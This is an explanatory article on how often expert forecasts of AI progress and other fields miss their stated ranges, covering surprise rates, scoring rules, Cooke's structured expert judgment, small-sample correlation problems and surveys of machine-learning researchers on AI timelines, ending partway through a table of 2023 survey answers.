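# How often AI experts are surprised, and what that means for safety planning

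## How surprise is measured

Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) usually include some measure of uncertainty, such as a range for a test score, a probability for an event, or a span of years. Once the forecast date has passed, anyone can check how often the outcomes matched what forecasters expected. Psychologists and risk analysts have done this in other fields for decades, and they commonly find that experts' ranges are too narrow. These checks matter for AI safety because companies and governments rely partly on forecasts to decide how early to prepare safeguards against a dangerous capability.

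In August 2021, machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt's group opened a contest to forecast the best scores on four benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems. One was MATH, a set of mathematics problems on which the best system then scored 6.9%. Forecasters on Hypermind, a platform that pays for accuracy, gave a central estimate of 12.7% for 30 June 2022. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) reports that the best score on that date was 50.3%, far into the tail of the forecasters' distribution.

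The forecasters may have been overconfident or only unlucky, and some evidence supports bad luck. The 50.3% result on MATH came out the day the question closed, so a deadline one day earlier would have given a quite different answer. Hypermind's software also capped the width of some distributions, though Eli Lifland, one of the entrants, thought it 90% likely that the result would have exceeded Lifland's own 95th percentile even without the cap. A well-calibrated 90% range should also miss about one time in ten.

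A single miss can show that a forecaster was overconfident if the forecaster gave the outcome a tiny probability. Usually the evidence has to come from a series of forecasts, made in advance, in which results fall outside the ranges more often than the forecaster said they would. The contest provides a short series of four. The result on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, also fell outside the forecasters' 90% range, while the other two results fell where the forecasters had put appreciable probability. If each range really had a 90% chance of containing the result, and the four results were independent, the chance of two or more misses would be about 5%. This suggests that the forecasters were overconfident, but the results were probably not independent.

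### Surprise rates and outcome percentiles

A stated range is an interval with a probability attached, such as a 90% range from 10 to 30. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside such ranges, and the surprise rate is the share that fall outside. Both can be interpreted only by comparing them with the stated probability. A surprise rate of 20% is far too high for 98% ranges, where 2% is expected, and too low for 50% ranges, where 50% is expected. A forecaster is well calibrated when the stated probabilities match how often the events happen.

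The surprise index is the surprise rate for the central 98% range, which leaves 1% at each end. A well-calibrated forecaster scores 2%, but experts in other fields commonly score 20% or more. Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff devised the index for measurements of physical constants such as the speed of light. *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999) reports that they defined it as the fraction of new results that lie more than 2.3 reported standard deviations from the old result. The two definitions agree for a normal distribution, since about 98% of the probability lies within 2.3 standard deviations of the mean.

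A count of misses doesn't show whether each outcome fell above or below the forecast range, or by how much. The outcome percentile, the point in the forecaster's distribution where the true value fell, captures both. In July 2022 Steinhardt made personal forecasts for June 2023, and *AI forecasting two years in* reports that the results fell at the 41st percentile for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, so progress was slightly slower than expected on MATH and somewhat faster on MMLU. Over many questions, a calibrated forecaster's outcome percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 100. If the forecaster's ranges are too narrow, the percentiles cluster near 0 and 100.

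If the surprises all fall beyond the same end of a forecaster's ranges, the forecaster has a bias, which is a consistent error in one direction, such as expecting progress later than it comes. A biased forecaster can have a high surprise rate even if the ranges are the right width. Widening them would lower the rate, but it would also add room on the side where no surprises occur, so it is better to shift the centre of the ranges.

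Many published AI forecasts give only a median, the value that the forecaster thinks the outcome has an even chance of exceeding. We can't calculate a surprise rate from medians alone, but a series of them can still reveal bias. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers of 421 survey respondents with results at the end of 2025. Results were above the median on four of five benchmarks. A fair coin gives four or more heads in five tosses 19% of the time, so the direction of the errors alone is weak evidence of bias.

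### What counts as a miss

Forecasts that give a range for a number are the easiest to score. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI forecasting, published a forecast in Planned Obsolescence of the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI for December 2026. Her median was $110 billion, with a 20th percentile of $60 billion and an 80th percentile of $300 billion. The 20th and 80th percentiles form a 60% range, and outcomes should fall outside such ranges 40% of the time. An outcome of $200 billion would be at about the 64th percentile if we interpolate in dollars, or about the 68th on a logarithmic scale. An outcome above $300 billion could be scored only as above the 80th percentile.

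Some forecasters publish low, central and high values without attaching probabilities to them, so there is no stated rate of surprise to compare with the actual rate. Hammitt and Shlyakhter describe US energy demand projections in this form. To score them, analysts had to assume that the low and high values marked a 68% range.

A single outcome can't prove a probability wrong unless the probability was 0% or 100%. But we can add up the probabilities over many events and compare the total with the number that happened. Cotra also listed five tasks that AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of 2026 and five harder ones with about a 20% chance. If those probabilities were well calibrated, we would expect AI to manage about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by then. By mid-August, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), AI had clearly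 managed two of the easier tasks (finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad) and had probably managed a third. It had not clearly managed any of the harder ones. One of these was writing a publishable mathematics paper from scratch, and it was unclear whether a proof should count when the AI might not be able to write it up acceptably.

The wording of a question can decide the score. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster (a generalist chosen for a record of accuracy in earlier tournaments), gives a 2% chance that AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers prizes for these seven famous mathematics problems. Under the question's rules, the institute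 must accept the solution, which it does no sooner than two years after publication. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, as Quanta Magazine reported. Mayland's 2% will still score well because the two-year wait runs past the deadline, and the same forecast would score equally well from someone who had never read the rules and thought the mathematics was out of reach.

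A forecaster who names the years by which an event has a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of happening has given an 80% range. Arrival before the 10% year is an early surprise, and an event that still hasn't happened by the 90% year is a late one. Some date forecasts need more care because they are conditional. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that outdoes skilled professionals at non-physical work) a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, assuming it arrives before 2100. The median expert puts the chance of arrival before 2100 at 80%, so someone who held exactly these views would give it a 20% chance of arriving by 2039.

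When forecasts are about dates, late surprises take decades to show. Scoring only the milestones that have already arrived will therefore find mostly ones that came early, even if the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. A fair count includes every milestone, arrived or not, and adds up the probabilities the forecaster gave to each one arriving by today. The sum is the expected number of arrivals. For example, if twenty milestones each had a 10% chance, about two should have arrived.

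Forecasts of "the highest score by December" have a milder form of the same defect. Because a record can only rise, a forecast can be proved too low in spring but can't be proved too high before 31 December, so scores taken during the year lean towards "faster than expected". For example, the institute's experts gave a median forecast of 3.4 hours for the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes 80% of the time. On 8 May the evaluator METR published a measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Cotra, who was forecasting the 50% version, had decided by March that the January figures were much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

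### Why a wide range is not enough

A forecaster who answers "between 0% and 100%" to every question about a benchmark will never be surprised, but those answers don't help a planner decide whether a safeguard has to be ready in six months or in three years. Ranges that are too wide eventually show up as bad calibration, since a well-calibrated forecaster has only a 0.5% chance of giving fifty 90% ranges in a row without a miss, but this takes a long record. Scoring rules address the problem sooner by rewarding narrow ranges as well as accuracy.

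The usual scoring rules for forecasts of events are the Brier score and the logarithmic score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. Lower scores are better, and both rules are "proper", meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating their true belief. If a forecaster believes the probability is *q* but states *p*, the expected Brier score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*². Its slope with respect to *p* is 2(*p* − *q*), so the expected score is lowest when *p* equals *q*.

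The Brier and logarithmic scores diverge when an event happens that a forecaster had almost ruled out. If the forecast was 5%, the Brier score is 0.90; if it was 0.1%, the score is 0.998, which is hardly worse. The corresponding logarithmic scores are 3.0 and 6.9, and they grow without limit as the forecast approaches zero. The logarithmic score therefore seems the better guide for rare and dangerous capabilities, although a single forecast of zero for an event that then happens makes a forecaster's total score infinite.

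The interval score, the counterpart for ranges, adds the width of the range to a penalty for missing. For a 90% range, the penalty is 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside. Suppose a forecaster had given 5 to 25 as a 90% range for the MATH score. The result was 50.3, which is 25.3 points above the range, so the penalty is 506. Adding the width of 20 gives a score of 526. The uninformative range from 0 to 100 would have scored 100, and a range from 5 to 60 would have scored 55.

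Roger Cooke, a mathematician who has long tested expert judgment, thinks rules of this sort are unfit for judging experts. *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke, 2022) gives the example of a forecaster who puts the chance of heads at one half on each of 100 tosses. The forecaster gets the same score whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times, though 100 heads should destroy all faith in the forecast. Another example concerns a quantity that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. One expert spreads all the probability between 0 and 0.7, which rules out 30% of the real outcomes, while another spreads it between 0.3 and 0.7, which rules out 60%. The two experts score equally under the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the interval score to a whole distribution. This is a defect for safety planning, because the harm is likely to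 lie among the outcomes that somebody ruled out.

Cooke's statistical-accuracy test scores an expert's whole record. In the version with three percentiles, each expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile for every quantity. These divide the possible outcomes into four bins, with expected shares *p* of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. The mismatch between the expert's record and these shares is 2*N* Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*), where *s* is the share of outcomes that landed in each bin and *N* is the number of questions. The score is the probability that a calibrated expert would show a mismatch at least that large, calculated from a chi-square distribution (here with three degrees of freedom).

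If three of ten outcomes fall in each middle bin and four fall above the 95th percentile, the statistic is 11.8 and the score is about 0.008. If two of those four misses fall below the 5th percentile instead, the statistic drops to 6.2 and the score rises to about 0.10. The surprise rate is 40% in both records, but the lopsided one scores lower because the test responds to bias as well as to ranges that are too narrow. Neither score is precise, since a calibrated expert would have only half an outcome in each outer bin on average, and Cooke warns that ten questions can reveal only large differences.

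Cooke's method scores the width of an expert's range separately from accuracy. This information score rises as the range narrows, and doubling it corresponds roughly to halving the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles. Cooke multiplies the information score by the accuracy score. Within a panel, information scores typically differ by a factor of less than three, while accuracy scores differ by several orders of magnitude. A narrow range therefore cannot make up for a bad record, and width matters mainly between experts of similar accuracy.

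### Small samples that are smaller than they look

The binomial distribution helps show how many misses are too many. If a forecaster is calibrated and the outcomes are independent, it gives the chance of each number of misses among ten 90% ranges: 34.9% for none, 38.7% for one, 19.4% for two, 5.7% for three and 1.3% for four or more.

| Independent outcomes | At least 1 miss | At least 2 | At least 3 | At least 4 |
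|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 26% | 7.0% | 1.3% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.8% | 0.1% | – |

If a forecaster gives 90% ranges for ten questions, four misses would be good evidence that the ranges are faulty, but fewer than four would not be good evidence that they are sound. A forecaster whose 90% ranges miss 30% of the time will still have three or fewer misses in about two out of three sets of ten questions. The count is even coarser with 98% ranges. If those ranges are sound, the chance of at least one miss in ten is 18% and the chance of at least two is 1.6%, so a surprise index from ten questions is close to useless as an estimate.

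These calculations assume that the ten outcomes are independent. If they move together so closely that they carry only as much information as three independent outcomes, the comparable result is one or more misses in three, which has a 27% chance. What looked like strong evidence of overconfidence may then be bad luck in an ordinary year. The comparison is rough, because 40% lies between one third and two thirds, and the chance of two or more misses in three is still only 2.8%.

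Even a modest correlation between outcomes can make ten of them equivalent to only three independent ones. A standard approximation estimates the equivalent number by dividing the number of outcomes *n* by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*, where *r* is the average correlation between them. For ten outcomes, the result is about three when *r* is about 0.26. At that correlation, the result stays below four no matter how many benchmarks are added.

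AI benchmark scores tend to rise together, since the same few models set the records on nearly all of them. Cotra registered a set of forecasts on 13 December 2024. About a week later OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, from 2% to 24%, and the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, from 55% to about 72%. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that scores on the benchmarks in its survey were quite correlated and suggested a single underlying capability as the reason. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines 37 benchmarks into one number, which can be used to estimate a model's score on each. Cotra took an index of 169 to imply about 85% on the main tiers of FrontierMath. For some models, even a version of the index specialised for mathematics adds little information. Epoch AI's *AI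 in math* puts two recent Claude models within one point of their general index.

Forecast errors on different benchmarks are only partly dependent. In the same 2025 survey, the median forecast was 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, and 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified. Ten benchmarks in one year therefore provide more evidence than one independent observation, but much less than ten. Forecasts for several different years, or about quantities less directly tied to the models, such as revenue, add more evidence than another dozen benchmarks would.

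Adding more forecasters does not make up for too few questions either. If 300 experts all miss one jump in one score, that is much closer to one surprise than to 300. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) examined 40 panels in which 698 experts had assessed 586 quantities, and found an average correlation of 0.39 between the outcome percentiles of experts on the same panel. Whether the truth fell outside their 90% ranges was much less correlated. Experts on the same panel seem to tend to make similar errors in their central estimates but differ in how wide they make their ranges.

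### Whose range

A panel's forecasts can also be scored against several different ranges, and published results mix them. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 specialists who are asked questions every month, and gives enough detail to compare three of these ranges. Each row shows a "middle half", from a 25th to a 75th percentile.

| | US work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | Share of new-drug sales from AI-discovered drugs, 2040 |
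|---|---|---|
| Typical individual's range | 9–28% | 10–43% |
| Pooled distribution of all experts | 7.3–34.6% | 8.4–53.8% |
| Spread of the experts' medians | 9–30% | 10–50% |

An individual's range expresses one person's doubt, so it is the range to score when testing whether experts are overconfident. (The top row uses the median of everyone's 25th percentiles and the median of everyone's 75th.) The pooled distribution also includes disagreement between forecasters. Across all the panel's questions that allowed a range, doubt within forecasters accounted for 49% of the variation and disagreement between them for 51%, so the pooled distribution is wider than the typical member's range and should produce surprises less often.

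Averaging the ends of experts' ranges is a wrong way to combine them. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives the example of two experts with 90% ranges of 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. The averaged range runs from 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either original range and covers values that both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging their probabilities instead produces a distribution that reaches from 0 to 11. A surprise rate computed from averaged ends may therefore reflect the averaging method more than the experts' judgment.

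The spread of medians does not imply how often outcomes should fall outside it. Murphy and colleagues warn that the bands in their charts of medians "are not confidence intervals". If three hundred people are each deeply unsure but have read the same trend line, their medians will form a narrow band, and an outcome outside it may still lie well within nearly all of their individual ranges.

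## How often experts in other fields are surprised

Psychologists have counted surprises since the late 1960s, and physicists, economists, auditors and epidemiologists have produced ranges that somebody later checked. These results give a baseline for AI forecasters.

### Laboratory studies

In a typical laboratory study, people give a probability distribution for a quantity that the experimenter can look up, such as the distance between two cities. They might name the values that they think the quantity has a 1%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 99% chance of falling below.

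In one of the early studies, reported in 1969, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa found twice as many true values outside people's 50% ranges as inside them, according to *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025). That is a surprise rate of about 67%, compared with the 50% expected from well-calibrated ranges. Drawing on that study and a 1982 review by Sarah Lichtenstein, Baruch Fischhoff and Lawrence Phillips, Hammitt and Shlyakhter put the typical results at 55–75% of true values outside the 50% range and 20–45% outside the 98% range. *Cognitive Challenges in Estimating Uncertainty* (2008), a draft chapter from the US Climate Change Science Program (CCSP), gives a wider spread for the surprise index, the share of true values outside the 98% range, from 5% in the best study to 50% in the worst.

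People seem to underestimate the chance of large errors more than that of small ones. If errors followed a normal distribution, people would have to make their 50% ranges about 1.5 times as wide to cut the surprise rate from 65% to 50%, and their 98% ranges about 2.2 times as wide to cut it from 30% to 2%. Alpert and Raiffa warned against simply telling people to widen their ranges, because the problem varied a great deal between questions and individuals.

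One possible cause is anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a starting number. CCSP describes an experiment in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune before asking people what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median answer was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45 when it stopped at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Someone who sets a range by working outward from a best guess may make it too narrow for the same reason.

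### Physical constants

Most laboratory studies ask undergraduates about matters they know little about, such as the gestation period of an Asian elephant, so the results may not apply to specialists. Physicists' published measurements are a good test of whether they do, because the physicists chose the questions, had their reputations at stake, and gave ranges without a psychologist asking for them.

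Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) collected successive measurements of the speed of light, Planck's constant, the charge of the electron and other constants, and applied their test of 2.3 standard deviations to each new result. *Kuhn's '5th Law of Thermodynamics'*, by Bokulich and Bocchi, lists values that the physicist Raymond Birge reviewed in 1929, and two of them illustrate the test. Jean Mercier measured the speed of light in 1924 as 299,700 km/s, with an uncertainty of 30. Albert Michelson's 1927 value was 299,796, with an uncertainty of 4. They differ by 96, or 3.2 times Mercier's uncertainty, so Michelson's result counts as a surprise if Mercier's figure was a standard deviation. If it was a "probable error", an older convention for a range with even odds of being right, the difference is only 2.2 standard deviations, just below the threshold. The modern value is about 299,792.

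Hammitt and Shlyakhter report that the surprise index for such measurements varied between about 10% and 40%. Some of the excess over 2% may not be overconfidence, because the new measurement has its own error. If the old and new measurements were equally precise and both error bars were right, about 10% of new results would lie more than 2.3 old standard deviations away. The expected rate falls to about 4% if the new measurement is twice as precise, and approaches 2% only if it is far more precise. An index of 10% is therefore weak evidence of overconfidence, while 40% is strong evidence.

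Physicists who recommend a value for general use are supposed to allow for every source of error, so this excuse applies less to them. CCSP notes that for about 25 years in the early twentieth century, the error bar on the recommended speed of light did not include today's best estimate. The bar covered only one standard deviation, and such bars should miss about a third of the time, but physicists took all those years to correct this miss.

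*Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) compares about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. It accounts for the second error bar by dividing the difference between two measurements by their combined uncertainty. The last column below gives an inflation factor, which is how many times larger the stated uncertainties would have to be to reach their promised coverage. It is the number of standard deviations that covered 95% of Bailey's pairs, divided by the 1.96 that should have covered them.

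| Measurements | More than 2 standard deviations apart | More than 3 apart | Inflation factor at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal errors, correctly stated | 4.6% | 0.27% | 1.0 |
| Medical research | 18% | 7.4% | 1.8 |
| Particle physics | 16% | 7.5% | 1.9 |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 8.2% | 2.0 |
| Physical constants | 22% | 14% | 3.7 |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 23% | 4.6 |

For physical constants, the share of pairs more than 2.3 standard deviations apart must lie between 14% and 22%, so Henrion and Fischhoff's finding still holds after the correction. The bottom row covers studies in which several laboratories measure the same thing without knowing the expected answer or one another's results. Some of those laboratories may be less careful than others, but the factor is 2.9 even when national laboratories compare important measurement standards.

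The main fault was unsuspected systematic error. Repeating a measurement shows how much the readings scatter, and averaging them reduces its effect, but neither reveals an error that shifts every reading the same way. Youden observed in *Systematic errors in physical constants* that two laboratories' values for a constant almost always differed by a large multiple of either laboratory's estimated error. Bailey gives an example from the Large Electron–Positron collider, where physicists were measuring the mass of the Z boson. For the first five years, nobody considered that current leaking from the local electric railway was flowing through the collider's vacuum pipe and disturbing its magnetic field.

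Astronomers also understated their errors in measuring the expansion rate of the universe until about 2000, according to *Hubble tensions* (2022). This was usually because they ignored systematic error and estimated the uncertainty instead of comparing independent methods. They then began to measure distances in several independent ways and to add an explicit, cautious allowance for any remaining systematic error.

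Expectations can also lead experimenters to agree on a wrong value. In 1915 Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas measured the electron's g-factor, a magnetic property that their model predicted to be 1. They got 1.02 ± 0.10, but the correct value is about 2. Jeng recounts in *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* that Samuel Barnett had found 2.0 and 2.3 at around the same time. After hearing of Einstein's result, Barnett repeated the experiments and reported values between 1.1 and 1.4. The historian Peter Galison suspects that Einstein and de Haas corrected the faults that raised their value but not those that lowered it.

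Henrion and Fischhoff found one quantity whose measurements agreed more closely than their error bars implied they should. It was a ratio between two versions of the ohm, the unit of electrical resistance, and everyone knew it should equal one. Jeng puts the chance of such close agreement at 1 in 200. Experts may therefore agree closely because they share an expectation, so their agreement is poor evidence that their errors are small.

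### What expertise changes

The physics record shows that specialists can be overconfident, but it does not compare them with anyone else. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008) made that comparison in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*. They asked 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology (IT) professionals for 90% ranges on 40 quantities. Half of the questions were about the university and half were about the IT industry, so each group was expert on one half and novice on the other. This design separates the effect of knowledge from other differences between the groups, such as age. The instructions told everyone to expect about four of their 40 ranges to miss the true value.

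On questions that asked for a percentage, the experts' ranges contained the true value 44% of the time and the novices' 41%, a difference that could easily be chance. The midpoints of the experts' ranges were closer to the truth, but their ranges were also narrower, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. On questions that asked for a quantity, the experts did somewhat better, at 43% against 36%. Their midpoints were again closer, and this time their ranges were no narrower. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that the students struggled to give wide enough ranges for the IT questions, where the average answer was over 27 billion.

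In a second experiment, 136 students guessed how well experts and novices had done on the percentage questions. They expected the experts' ranges to contain the truth about 75% of the time. A planner who relies on a range because a specialist gave it makes the same mistake. The specialist's central estimate deserves more trust than a layperson's, but the range may need to be widened by just as large a factor.

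Other comparisons of experts and novices have had mixed results. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* reports that non-experts, even those who were good with numbers, were more overconfident than experts. *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* reports that researchers were more overconfident about the studies they knew best and did no better overall than trainees.

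The ranges professionals give in their own fields have a poor record, with one exception. The table shows surprise rates, calculated from hit rates. Except for the COVID-19 experts, all the figures come from McKenzie and colleagues, who review several earlier studies.

| Who gave the ranges | Stated range | Promised surprise rate | Actual surprise rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising, petroleum and money-management professionals | 90% or 95% | 5–10% | 40–60% |
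| Experts and informed novices forecasting exchange rates a day and a week ahead | 90% | 10% | 44–60% |
| Students and IT professionals on their home subjects | 90% | 10% | 56–57% |
| Experts forecasting COVID-19 totals for the end of the year | 75% | 25% | over 50% |
| Auditors estimating account balances, after training | 98% | 2% | 7% |

This largely answers the objection about trivia. An experimenter can make people look overconfident by picking trivia questions with surprising answers, but can't do this when asking for forecasts of next week's exchange rate, because nobody knows the answer yet.

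Reputation is also a poor guide to which experts are good. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, asked 123 life scientists in six workshops to rate how well they and the others would do on factual questions. Peers' ratings of a person agreed closely with that person's own rating and usually rose with experience, but they had no statistically significant correlation with the accuracy of people's best guesses in any workshop.

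### The record of expert panels

Cooke's method scores experts on questions from their field whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn, rather than relying on the experts' reputations. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) examined 33 panels from 2006 to 2015, whose clients included the European Commission and the US Environmental Protection Agency. Each panel had 4 to 21 experts, who answered 7 to 17 such questions.

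Within a panel, the best expert's accuracy score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's (a geometric mean across the panels). These scores are probabilities, so if the best expert scored 0.5, the worst would score about 0.0000006. An expert would score slightly better than that, about 0.000001, if seven of ten true values were above the expert's stated 95th percentile. In 26 of the 33 panels, the best expert's record passed a test of calibration at the 5% level. Some of those experts may only have been lucky, since each was the best of several people on a short set of questions.

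How the organisers combine the experts' answers also matters. In Colson and Cooke's review, forecasts made by averaging the experts' percentiles failed the 5% test in 18 of the 33 panels. Well-calibrated forecasts would be expected to fail in only one or two.

Colson and Cooke also compared giving every expert equal weight with giving more weight to those who scored well. They set the weights using some of the questions and scored the result on the others. Performance weighting had the better combined score in 26 of the 33 panels. It did better because it was about twice as informative, but its accuracy score was about 75% of the score for equal weights. A planner who mainly wants to avoid surprises may therefore do better with a plain average of everyone's probabilities, though the range will be wider.

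### Forecasts of technology

Forecasts of other technologies are probably the closest comparison for AI forecasts, and they tend to have ranges that are too narrow and central estimates that are inaccurate. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* compared energy cost forecasts starting from various earlier years with the costs observed in 2019. Statistical models captured the 2019 values better than experts did, and the models' medians were closer. For 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models. Both the experts and the models underestimated progress in almost all the technologies, so much of the error would have remained even with wider ranges.

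Experts' past errors are not always a reliable guide to the direction of their future ones. The 2014 Ebola outbreak was less severe than experts had predicted, but COVID-19 caused many more infections and deaths than most experts predicted in the survey described above. Lowering COVID-19 forecasts because of the Ebola error would have made them less accurate. The energy result is stronger evidence of a lasting bias because it covers many technologies and several starting years, though the technologies' costs may have fallen for shared reasons.

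Technical experts may also think too little about factors outside the technology. In a pilot study of technology forecasting, forecasters who were briefed on policy, economic and social factors before answering gave wider ranges than those who had no help. This is encouraging if the unaided ranges were too narrow, which we can tell only by comparing them with the outcomes.

### How the format of the question matters

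Another objection is that people give narrow ranges because "give a 90% range" is an unnatural request. This objection has some merit. In the usual format, the analyst sets the confidence level and the expert gives the two ends of the range. In an alternative format, the expert gives the lowest realistic value, the highest, a best guess, and how confident they are that the range contains the truth. The analyst then converts every range to the same confidence level. For example, if the distribution is normal, a range of 20 to 40 given with 60% confidence becomes an 80% range of about 15 to 45.

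*How To Survey Confidence* cites a test of the four-question format in which 80% ranges contained the truth 68.1% of the time. The surprise rate was about 32% instead of the expected 20%, which is much better than most of the results above. This still shows overconfidence of 11.9 percentage points, give or take about 8. The improvement is relative to earlier studies, which may have used harder questions.

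The auditors in the table did better still. They gave several percentiles instead of a single range, received detailed training, and could revise their answers after consulting the experimenters. Their 50% and 80% ranges were, if anything, too wide. McKenzie and colleagues point out that nobody can tell how much of the auditors' better performance came from the training and how much from knowing about auditing.

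Interviews and discussion seem to help too. Across 19 surveys of 215 experts on energy technology, those who answered in person expressed more uncertainty on average. In *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts*, ecologists gave wider ranges after a group workshop than before it. Burgman and colleagues found that discussion improved the average accuracy of best guesses in all six of their workshops. Format therefore explains part of the overconfidence, but not all of it, since physicists were overconfident without anyone asking them for a range.

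### Fields with fast feedback

Weather forecasters are the standard example of good calibration. Hammitt and Shlyakhter cite work by Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler showing that meteorologists were well calibrated on both the chance of rain and the day's highest and lowest temperatures. Forecasters make many similar forecasts and soon learn the results. Burgman and colleagues add that the feedback is personal and unambiguous, because everyone knows who made the forecast and what the weather turned out to be.

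Fast feedback may not be necessary for good calibration. Hammitt and Shlyakhter also report that physicians gave reasonably well-calibrated probabilities of patients' survival, although physicians do not routinely state such probabilities. In a three-year tournament on geopolitical events, the confidence of thousands of forecasters roughly matched their accuracy. The organisers had designed the questions and the forecasters' interactions to improve the results, so this finding may not apply to experts answering a survey.

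Experts who get regular feedback can still be overconfident. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) describes an analysis of 16,559 economic forecasts made since 1968 by professionals who received regular feedback. On average they were 53% confident and were right 23% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were right only about two-thirds of the time. The survey behind these forecasts asks economists to assign probabilities to fixed ranges, such as inflation between 1% and 2%, according to the New York Fed. The overconfidence therefore does not depend on asking people to choose the ends of a range.

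Economists' calibration depends heavily on how far ahead they are forecasting. Researchers at the New York Fed (2024) analyzed forecasts from 1982 to 2022 (Axios, *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look*, 2024) and found that economists' stated uncertainty roughly matched their errors at short horizons but was too low beyond a year. Economists apparently underestimate how much underlying conditions can change. The same person can therefore be well calibrated about the next few months and overconfident about the next few years.

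### Which of these fields AI forecasting resembles

Forecasting benchmark scores a few months ahead has some of the advantages of weather forecasting. The result is a number, it arrives on a known date, and forecasters can see how wrong they were. But a weather forecaster can collect hundreds of results in a year, which would take decades for someone who forecasts a handful of benchmarks a year. Benchmarks also change as AI systems reach the top scores, so lessons from an old test may not apply to its replacement.

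AI forecasts several years ahead are more like the economists' longer forecasts and the energy forecasts, because conditions have time to change. AI forecasters who extend the same published trend lines also risk the physicists' problem of shared expectations, and unlike the astronomers, they have few independent methods to compare. Feedback on forecasts of when artificial general intelligence will arrive may take decades, and even then people may disagree about whether it has arrived.

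Most surveys of AI specialists also ask for percentiles or probabilities with little training or discussion, as the laboratory studies do. A planner who has no track record for a group of specialists could reasonably start by guessing that the specialists' 90% ranges will miss three to six times in ten. The guess should be lower for short-term forecasts by people who have practised and tracked their accuracy.

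## Surveys of machine-learning researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed people who publish at leading machine-learning conferences in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. It released the results of the 2024 survey in 2026. The questions have hardly changed, so we can compare answers across rounds and, increasingly, with what happened. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar survey from 2019.

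| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Year with a 50% chance of human-level AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | – | 2061 |
| 2019 | 296 | 20% | 2060 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 |

The 2019 row counts only those of the 524 respondents whose forecasts were usable. The definitions of human-level AI also differ. AI Impacts asks when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Zhang and colleagues set a lower bar, asking when machines will be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Their respondents still gave almost the same date.

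The respondents are experts on AI research, but most have no special interest in forecasting it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to when human-level AI would arrive. The invitation described the topic vaguely and offered $50 so that more than just enthusiasts would reply. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may still overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field. Industry researchers may also be underrepresented. They were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and companies build most of the largest models.

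### Asking for a year or a probability

AI Impacts puts its questions about dates in two forms and assigns each respondent to one of them at random. Half of the respondents name the number of years until an event has a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of having happened, which gives an 80% range. The other half give the probability that it will happen within 10, 20 and 40 or 50 years. If people held definite beliefs about the future, the two forms would produce the same curve. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists the median answers on human-level AI from 2023:

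| Respondents who named years | Respondents who named probabilities |
|---|---|
| 10% chance after 5 years | 10% chance within 10 years |
| 50% chance after 20 years | 30% chance within 20 years |
| 90% chance after 50 years | 50% chance within 40 years |

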